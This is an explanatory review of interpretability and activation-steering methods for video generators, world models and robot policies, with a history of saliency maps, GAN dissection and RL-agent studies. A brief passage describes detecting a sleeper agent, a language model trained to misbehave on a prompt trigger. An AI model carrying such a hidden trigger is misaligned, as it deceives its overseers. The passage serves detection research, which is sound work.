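# Interpreting and Steering Video Models, World Models and Robot Policies

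## Pixel-space models and what a text interface gives the interpreter

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Steering means changing those intermediate values while the network runs to alter its output, without changing its trained weights. Most methods for both come from work on language models, whose inputs and outputs are words. Researchers now apply these methods to models that take in video and output pixels, predicted futures or robot arm movements.

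Interpretability has progressed more slowly for vision and video models than for language models. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025), which presents a software toolkit for vision and video models, attributes part of the lag to missing tools and, for video, to the amount of computing required. Better tools will fix some of that, but they won't fix the lack of text. Researchers who study a language model rely on its words without noticing it, and a model of pixels or motor commands has few words or none.

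### Four kinds of model

Most of these models are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and keep one long list of numbers for each. For video, a token is a small block of pixels. The list the network computes at a given layer and position is called an activation, and the running total that every layer adds its output to is called the residual stream.

A **video encoder** takes a clip as input and outputs only activations. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta, *V-JEPA 2*, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the internal representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The network never outputs pixels, even during training. The current version is V-JEPA 2.1, from March 2026.

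A **video generator** such as Wan produces a video from a written prompt, sometimes with a first frame. It works by diffusion, as described in the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026). During training, the network receives real videos with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Each pass is called a denoising step. The network, a diffusion transformer (DiT), works on a compressed version of the video, and a separate network expands the final result into frames. Wan 2.1 compresses video fourfold in time and eightfold along each side of the frame, according to the glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*.

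A **world model** predicts how an environment will change, often given an agent's action. With $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, it learns the distribution

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2-AC on their encoder using less than 62 hours of robot video. The model takes the current frame, the gripper's position and a proposed action, and predicts the encoder's representation of the next frame. A planner then tries many actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of a goal image.

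A **robot policy** outputs motor commands, usually as an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands from a single call. π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model that already handles images and text. These four kinds of model are becoming less distinct because world-action models use a video or world model as the core of a robot policy.

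### How much text goes in, and how much comes out

Some of these models use no text. V-JEPA 2 learned from uncaptioned video. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as a recurrent world model for reinforcement learning, and it works from observations, actions and rewards. ACT, a robot policy, maps camera images and joint positions to arm movements. Researchers can attach a language model afterwards, but the words then come from the attached model. Assran and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2, and the combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos.

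Text-to-video models and VLAs take text in and give none back. Chat models do both.

Many of the published steering results come from models that take text as input but don't output any, though a paper's title may mention only video or robots. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) looked for a direction that separates safe from unsafe generations inside a text-to-video model, where an experimenter can sort activations by prompt. Learning to connect pictures to captions may also lead the network to organise its activations around things people have words for, but it's unclear how strong this effect is. *Gen4U* (2026) points out that although video diffusion models see a great deal of text, training never explicitly optimises their internal states to match text representations. Still, a steering success in Wan or π0.5 is weak evidence that the same method would work in DreamerV3 or ACT, which take no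 text.

### Probes, patching, dictionaries and steering vectors

Most work in this field uses four methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives standard formulas for all of them.

A **probe** is a small model that predicts a known quantity from activations. The usual kind is linear:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To probe a video encoder for the direction of time, a researcher collects clips, reverses half of them, and checks whether the probe can identify the reversed ones. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports 80.8 percent accuracy for one V-JEPA encoder and 65.3 percent for SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures.

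**Activation patching** replaces activations in one run with activations from another. Let $M$ be some score of the output, $f(x)$ the normal run on input $x$, and $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement values for a set of components $S$. The effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big).$$

A large effect means those components matter for that score on that input. Replacing activations throughout a robot episode is called injection.

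A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary entries and $z$ holds the amount of each. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. Researchers hope that each entry is a feature, a direction that tracks one recognisable property. They don't have to decide in advance which properties to look for, and this is the method's great attraction. The entries are less solid than they look, though: Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

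A **steering vector** is a direction that a researcher adds to activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A popular way to get $v$ is to subtract the mean activation over one set of examples from the mean over another.

Suppose a video model's activations had only three numbers each, rather than the hundreds or thousands in a real model. Two clips of a ball rolling left give (1, 4, 0) and (3, 2, 0), with mean (2, 3, 0). Two clips of a ball rolling right give (5, 2, 1) and (7, 4, 1), with mean (6, 3, 1). The difference of means, right minus left, is $v$ = (4, 0, 1). The middle number of $v$ is 0 because that number varies from clip to clip but has the same mean in both sets. Adding half of $v$ to the activation of a new leftward clip, (2, 5, 1), gives (4, 5, 1.5).

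The same vector can also serve as a simple probe. An activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number of $v$. The leftward mean scores 8 and the rightward mean 25, so the dividing line is the midpoint, 16.5. The new clip scores 9 before steering and 17.5 after, so the probe now classifies the ball as rolling right. Only running the rest of the model can show whether steering changes the output.

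### What words make easy

The loss of a text interface is most obvious when naming features. To find out what a feature in a language model represents, a researcher can read the passages where it is most active or check which next words it makes more likely. Reading the text also exposes mistakes quickly. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "starts with S" that doesn't activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature has taken over that case. For a video feature, the researcher has to look at a grid of image patches or clips instead. If they all show a hand near a cup, in warm light, moving left, it is unclear which of these the feature represents. A feature's effect on the output is even harder to interpret because, as Joseph and colleagues point out, vision models have no standard dictionary of patches and usually no next-token scores to inspect. In a robot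 policy, a feature might speed up the elbow joint a little, which could be part of reaching, avoiding an obstacle, or no behavior we have a name for.

Words also make it easy to build two inputs that differ in one respect. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and others used such a pair in 2024 to detect a sleeper agent, a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in its prompt. They took a question asking whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered it once with "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the activations. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent (50 is chance, 100 is perfect).

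A clip of a rolling ball has no equivalent to changing one word in a sentence. Reversing the ball's motion changes pixels in every frame, along with the shadow and whatever the ball had been hiding. Experimenters can use a simulator to render the same scene twice with one setting changed, but the findings may hold only for simulated scenes. They can also play real clips backwards, mirror them or change their speed, the three transformations that *V-JEPA-LM* examines. These transformations have side effects, such as a reversed clip of pouring water showing something impossible. With a text-to-video model, experimenters can change a word in the prompt, but the new word may well rearrange the whole scene.

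An interpreter can also ask a chat model to write out its reasoning, and several techniques go further by turning its activations into text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt and lets the model complete it. LatentQA and activation oracles train a language model to answer questions about activations. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) applies this approach to images. It connects an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium through a small network that compresses the generator's activations into 64 tokens, and trains the combination on about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs. At step 6 of 28, when the picture is still a blur, the combined model answered questions about the finished image far better than a larger vision-language model given the blurry picture. Shuffling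 the activations between images sharply reduced its accuracy, so it wasn't just guessing from the questions.

This is a good result, but it required two other models because the generator can't answer questions itself. A language model had to learn to interpret the generator's activations from scratch, and another model had to write the training questions from prompts and finished images, so the answers favour the topics those questions covered. Half-finished frames are the nearest thing an image generator has to written reasoning, and in this experiment they revealed much less than the activations did.

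However, losing the ability to ask questions may matter less than it seems. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activation-reading tools gave no advantage over reading transcripts for predicting a language model's behaviour. They also cite a study showing that a system can pass the standard tests of such tools without access to the model's internals.

The last advantage of text is that it is very easy to score, which probably matters as much as the others. A script can count refusals in ten thousand replies, and for patching, the score $M$ can be the difference between the model's scores for two candidate words, with no need to generate a full reply. Generated video needs a person or another model to watch it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) corrupted the blocks of video generators one at a time and used its own probes to measure how physically plausible the resulting videos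 were. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the score then depends on whatever those probes picked up, right or wrong. Motor commands are numbers, so it's easy to measure how far an intervention changed them. Finding out whether the robot then picks up the cup takes a full episode, and Mei and colleagues stress how expensive real-world trials are in hardware and labour.

### What stays hard even with captions

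Suppose every video came with a perfect description. Several problems would remain.

Many important quantities in video and robotics, such as speed, distance and angle, are continuous, but a steering vector built from two groups of examples only gives a straight line between them. Suppose a model stores the direction of motion as a point on a circle, with right at (1, 0), up at (0, 1) and left at (−1, 0). A straight line from right to left passes through (0, 0), which represents no direction. To change the direction smoothly, the intervention has to follow the circle. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a spline, a smooth curve fitted to the path that activations take over time.

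Choosing where to intervene is also difficult because video models split a clip into many tokens. V-JEPA 2 uses blocks of 2 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, so a clip of 64 frames at 384 by 384 pixels becomes 32 × 24 × 24 = 18,432 tokens. Video generators have the same problem on a larger scale. Averaging over all the tokens can remove important information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs by Grant and others in which averaging across token positions destroyed the information needed for acting, even though the averaged activations still allowed a good reconstruction. *Pulling The REINS* avoids choosing a location by adding one direction to every token in space and time, but this means it can't change one object without also affecting its neighbour.

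Using only the tokens where the object sits isn't reliable either. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on V-JEPA 2 did poorly at labelling the parts of an image, scoring 22.2 on the ADE20K benchmark. Training had checked only the network's predictions for hidden patches, so they suspected that the tokens for visible patches had come to store summaries of the whole scene. When they also penalized prediction errors for visible patches, the score rose to 33.9. So the tokens covering a ball in V-JEPA 2 may hold only part of what the network has computed about the ball.

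Time makes this worse. Each V-JEPA 2 token initially represents only two frames, so later layers have to combine information across tokens to represent anything slower. Editing the activations for one moment of a collision may also contradict the unedited activations for the moments before and after it.

In a generator, the same layer also runs again at every denoising step on a cleaner input, and its activations may carry different information each time. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate reader for each of three steps. The readers' answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little between step 6 and step 21, while their answers about texture, clothing and colour improved a lot. Findings from one model may not apply to another, because *Gen4U* found one peak across layers and noise levels in Wan 2.2 and two in Google's Veo 3.

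A robot policy's actions affect its later inputs by changing the physical world, whereas each word a chat model writes is added directly to its input. If an injected activation moves the gripper two centimetres, the next camera image is different and so are all the activations after it. Within a few steps, the run that supplied the activations and the run that receives them may no longer be in the same situation. An intervention with a small effect on a single frame can make the whole episode fail, and the policy can also correct for a large effect until no difference remains.

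### Encoded versus used

Probes are the easiest of these methods to apply to video and robots. But a successful probe shows at most that information is *encoded*, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. It doesn't show that the information is *used*, meaning that changing it changes the model's output in the expected way.

In the classic demonstration, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only do well on the control task by memorising which word has which tag. They called the gap between the real score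 and the control score *selectivity*.

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted parts of speech from ELMo's representations with 97.3 percent accuracy, but it also reached 92.8 percent on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and only 71.2 percent on the random labels. The larger probe's high score therefore reflected its own capacity to learn labels more than what ELMo represents. The control also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 to 96.6 percent, but the second had higher selectivity (the gap between real and control accuracy), 31.4 to 26.0. One possible reason is that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, and a probe can predict most parts of speech from word identity alone.

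*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for that task just memorises each word's label.

The control also depends on words recurring in text, which lets a probe apply memorised labels to new sentences. Video clips don't recur, so if each clip gets its own random label, no probe can score above chance on new clips, however powerful it is, and the control is useless. A researcher could instead give random labels to recurring objects or scenes, but would then have to decide what counts as the same object.

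The same risk exists in video. SigLIP processes each frame separately and computes nothing about motion, but *V-JEPA-LM* reports that a linear probe on SigLIP's features identified the direction of motion with 97.4 percent accuracy, compared with 98.8 percent for V-JEPA. Presumably the probe computed the motion itself by comparing positions across frames.

Even a perfectly selective probe leaves the question of use open, since a network can carry information that no later layer picks up. Testing that takes an intervention. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

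$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, provided the removal didn't damage something else along the way. If it doesn't, the model may simply hold a second copy elsewhere. Patching and steering test the opposite case, where the researcher puts information in and looks for the matching change in the output. They can mislead too, because an added vector may push the output the right way through some route the model never normally takes.

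Video generators may represent much more about physics internally than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* trained probes on the internal states of Wan, LTX and CogVideoX to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. On average, these probes did better than probes on dedicated encoders, including V-JEPA 2. Yet Mei and colleagues report that video generators still produce objects that vanish or deform in physically impossible ways.

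## Image networks and game-playing agents, 2013 to 2025

Researchers inspected networks that have no text interface well before anyone tried it on robot policies. From 2013 to 2025 they worked mostly on image classifiers, image generators and agents that play simple games. Their early methods produced pictures for a person to interpret, and for several years few people checked whether the pictures reflected what the network had learned. Later researchers edited the networks and measured what changed, which gives much better evidence that a network uses the information it contains.

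### Heatmaps and their critics

Most networks of this period were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. Each channel keeps the layout of the image, so its top-right corner corresponds to the top-right corner of the image.

A saliency map colours in the parts of an image that mattered most for the network's output, or at least that is the intention. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described the simplest version in 2013. If $S(x)$ is the score a classifier gives to a class for image $x$, the map is the gradient

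$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, so many variants followed. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image $b$ to the real one. For pixel $i$ the result is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 S'_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt,$$

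where $S'_i$ is the gradient of the score for that pixel and $t$ runs from 0 at the blank image to 1 at the real one.

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. They started from the output layer and worked down, recomputing the maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the network learned. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation didn't, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In another test, they trained networks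 on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

For integrated gradients, randomizing the weights reduced the correlation between the old and new maps to about zero with the signs of the values included, but a person could still make out the bird in the new map. This is because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so they are also 0 in the map, and the digit's shape shows up whatever the weights are.

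*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomization test depends on the images. It uses pictures of two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map has to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test doesn't prove a method useless. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. Researchers still use the original test; for example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes its classifier layer by layer and counts the low similarity between the maps as support for its method.

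Saliency maps also became popular for explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. Atari video games were a standard setting for this training. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made these maps by blurring small regions of the screen and measuring how the agent's choice of action changed. They proposed using the maps to check whether an agent was deciding for the right reasons, and found that the maps helped non-experts reason better about agents.

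*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent saw a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using a version of the Atari games that let them change the state of the game rather than the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. But when they slid the bricks sideways, the highlight grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the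 other. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the highlight either. The highlighted pixels may have mattered in that frame, but the explanation that the agent aims for tunnels failed the test.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. When the experimenters showed random scores or kept resetting the display to zero, the agent did worse, often because it died early, so it was using the score. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same whichever false score they showed, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

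The last explanation was that the agent attends more to enemies as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were weakly correlated (−0.275) for one of five enemies. This correlation fell to −0.028 when the experimenters moved the enemies. Someone who had only observed the game could have reported the first correlation as a finding.

### Switching units on and off in an image generator

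A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes an image from a list of random numbers. It learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that generate scenes such as churches, kitchens and dining rooms. They asked whether the network stores information about a tree in a few channels ("units") that an experimenter can separate from the rest. They took the presence of that information for granted, because every layer of a generator must contain everything needed to finish the image, which is also true of video generators.

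To find candidates, they enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the image, marked the places where it exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the area covered by each kind of object. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, or intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\right|}.$$

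Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged grid of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold and $s_c(x)$ marks the pixels that show object $c$. Suppose a unit marks 40 pixels, a table covers 60, and 25 are in both. The combined area is 75 pixels, so the IoU is 25/75, or about 0.33. One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even when they differed in colour and shape or were seen from different viewpoints. In that layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

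The network's first layer had almost no units that matched an object, layers 4 to 7 had many, and units from layer 10 onwards matched edges, colours and materials.

A unit that lights up wherever there is a tree may still have no role in drawing it. Bau and colleagues therefore forced sets of units to zero, giving an image $x_a$, or to a fixed high value, giving $x_i$, and measured the difference in how much of the object appeared:

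$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $P$ is the set of locations they changed. Objects usually depended on several units at once. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to find a small set with a large effect. As they removed more of the tree units from the church generator, the trees thinned out and the buildings stayed. Forcing the same units on at a chosen spot made trees appear there. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a summary of the work, lists a more practical use: finding the units that cause visible glitches and switching them off.

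The method's weakness is that $s_c(x)$ came from a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns each pixel to a class, because nobody had labelled the generated images. The model was trained on ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled regions, and recognised 336 kinds of object, 29 object parts and 25 materials. A unit could only be named after something on that list, or after its top, bottom, left or right half. The same model was also used to check whether the trees had gone, so its mistakes could affect both the naming and the test. This is a minor worry for trees, because anyone can see that they are missing, but it would matter much more for a property that people can't check at a glance. Sparse autoencoders later replaced single units in much of this work, and their features have the same naming problem.

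### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Feature visualization tries to draw what a unit responds to. Starting from random noise, an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image to make the unit as active as possible:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x a_u(x).$$

The method works well on classifiers of ordinary photographs. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried it on an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, but beyond the first layer it produced only clouds of colour. They tried jittering the images, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent on randomly generated graphics, but none of these helped. Their best guess is that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the network can recognise objects from a few pixels, and that such shortcuts respond unpredictably to the unusual images optimisation produces. They used real frames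 instead, showing the patches that activated each direction most.

The agent takes in a single 64-by-64-pixel image and has no memory. It outputs an action and a value, which is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues looked for the activations that raised or lowered this value by applying integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of to the pixels. They then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few combinations, which corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

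This made some of the agent's mistakes easy to explain. Once, the value rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Another time, it fell from 94 to 85 percent when the crouching agent itself activated the buzzsaw feature.

Hilton and colleagues checked their labels by trying to stop the agent from detecting the labelled objects. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the part of the activation along a feature's direction, in effect a permanent form of amnesic probing. Over 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw direction raised deaths by buzzsaw from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels and left deaths from left-moving enemies at 0.16 percent. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, but by less,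 perhaps because enemies can turn round.

So the agent used these features, and the labels were about right. But the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, because when the experimenters made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.2 percent of levels, far more often than the edited agent did with visible ones. Further rounds of editing never made the agent more than roughly 50 percent blind to buzzsaws without damaging other abilities.

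An agent also does not necessarily pursue every feature that affects its value estimate. Coins raised the CoinRun network's estimate, but because every level ended with a coin, a coin also signaled that the level was nearly over. When other researchers moved the coin in tests, agents trained with it always at the far right ran past it to the end of the level.

Hilton and colleagues also found readable features only in agents trained on many levels. Two researchers rated features from agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. On average, they judged 20 percent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 percent in those trained on 100,000. Over the same range, the agents' success rate on new levels rose from about 63 to 99 percent. The ratings were very subjective. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable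 and the other 8.75 percent. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training data leads to interpretable features, but they call this explanation "highly unproven". If it holds, models trained on huge collections of video may also have interpretable features.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations at different points in training. Many concepts became predictable with good accuracy around the time that its knowledge of openings developed rapidly, which suggests that it learned a great deal of what people know about chess in a short period.

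AlphaZero's training did not reward human-like thinking, so this result is striking, but it concerns only what the network encodes. The timing makes a link between that encoding and AlphaZero's play more plausible, but does not test it.

A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't already have. It kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn and that stood out from human games, then turned them into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters to study. Finding a direction in AlphaZero that has no human name is easier than explaining what it represents. The puzzles had to convey each concept through chess positions, and interpreting those positions required grandmasters.

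### The maze agent and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent with two goals. Langosco and others had trained it to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The network takes an image of the maze as input and has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

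Mini and colleagues first studied only the agent's behaviour at the squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps, although walls make it irrelevant to an efficient route. The agent seems to be more attracted to cheese that is closer on the screen.

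About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for 32,768 activations in all. By inspecting these channels, the researchers found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They then used activation patching, running the network on one maze while replacing the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when it had the cheese in the same place.

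That is decent evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, but a stricter measurement gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching shifted the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Most of the effect on this measure therefore came from something other than the cheese's position. Patching eleven other channels, chosen at random, shifted the probabilities by 0.54 and 0.60 percent, respectively.

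The best-known experiment changed a single number. Mini and colleagues set one activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5, at a position corresponding to some other part of the maze, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to the target. If the agent gives probability $p_i$ to the right move at step $i$ of a route with $n$ steps, the score is

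$$(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

On 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average per-step probability over all targets was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These averages don't measure how often the agent reached its target. If every step of a ten-step route had probability 0.647, the agent would have about a 1.3 percent chance of walking it without a wrong move or pause. The true success rate is presumably higher, because the agent can still arrive after a detour.

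The agent was easy to redirect to squares near its usual path to the top-right corner and harder to redirect elsewhere. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The CoinRun agent similarly had backup ways of detecting buzzsaws.

They also made a steering vector from a single pair of inputs, the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting position in both. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

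Subtracting the cheese vector seems mostly to hide cheese at one location, rather than reduce how strongly the agent pursues cheese in general. It usually had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A steering vector can therefore change behaviour in the way its name suggests but through a different mechanism, as a comparison with a cheese-free maze showed here.

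### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent that heads for cheese needs to represent only where the cheese is now. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan of future moves inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible.

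The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It is a convolutional network with memory, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent receives the board as symbols (wall, box, target and so on) rather than pixels, so it doesn't have to interpret images. It solves 97.3 percent of new levels.

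Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square. For each square, it would represent the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for either. They recorded thousands of episodes, labeled each square according to what the agent went on to do, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from only the 32 numbers at that square.

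For box pushes, the probes' average F1 score over the five possible answers (a measure of accuracy that gives rare answers equal weight) was about 0.93 in the second layer, compared with 0.25 for a probe trained on the symbol at that square. For the agent's own steps, the scores were 0.86 and 0.23. A 160-parameter probe applied to one square can't compute a route across the board, so the network must have done so. Probes used to test a rival hypothesis, that the agent stores an ordered list of its next ten actions, only slightly beat their baseline despite having 64 times as many parameters.

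When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes between boxes and targets. Several routes grew at once over successive passes through the network, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Forcing the agent to stand still for its first five moves gave it 15 extra passes, and the arrows became more accurate. In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to wait three moves to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. Longer corridors should require more waiting if a search has to work its way back along them.

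The evidence so far shows only that the agent encodes the plan. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They took the probe's vector for the answer they wanted and added it, as a steering vector, to the activations at individual squares.

They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The percentages are averages over five sets of vectors on 200 levels of each type.

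| Layer edited | Agent's own path, probe vectors | Agent's own path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors redirected the agent's own path about 30 percent of the time, with standard deviations above 30 points across random sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Leaving out the "never" edits also sharply reduced success for the agent's own path, so part of the effect in the second column probably comes from blocking one route rather than inserting a plan for the other. The box results in layer 3 are more convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

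Bush and colleagues ran an experiment in which the edits improved the agent's play, which is even stronger evidence because random damage rarely does that. They collected 200 of the blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. When they added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box out of the way, the agent solved levels it had always failed.

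They repeated the study on other networks, and two of the results bear on the gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. In a version with nine layers, probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to the box's route worked much better at layer 6. In a plain convolutional network without memory, edits worked very well at the first layer, even though probes were less accurate there than at later layers. Choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong layer in both networks.

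### Small networks and a simulator with the answers

These networks were tiny compared with current video models. The maze agent had 3.5 million parameters, and the CoinRun agent had 32 channels in the relevant layer. Researchers found the cheese channels by looking through all 128 channels of the maze network. Even so, neither the CoinRun nor the maze researchers found every part of the network that tracked the object they were studying.

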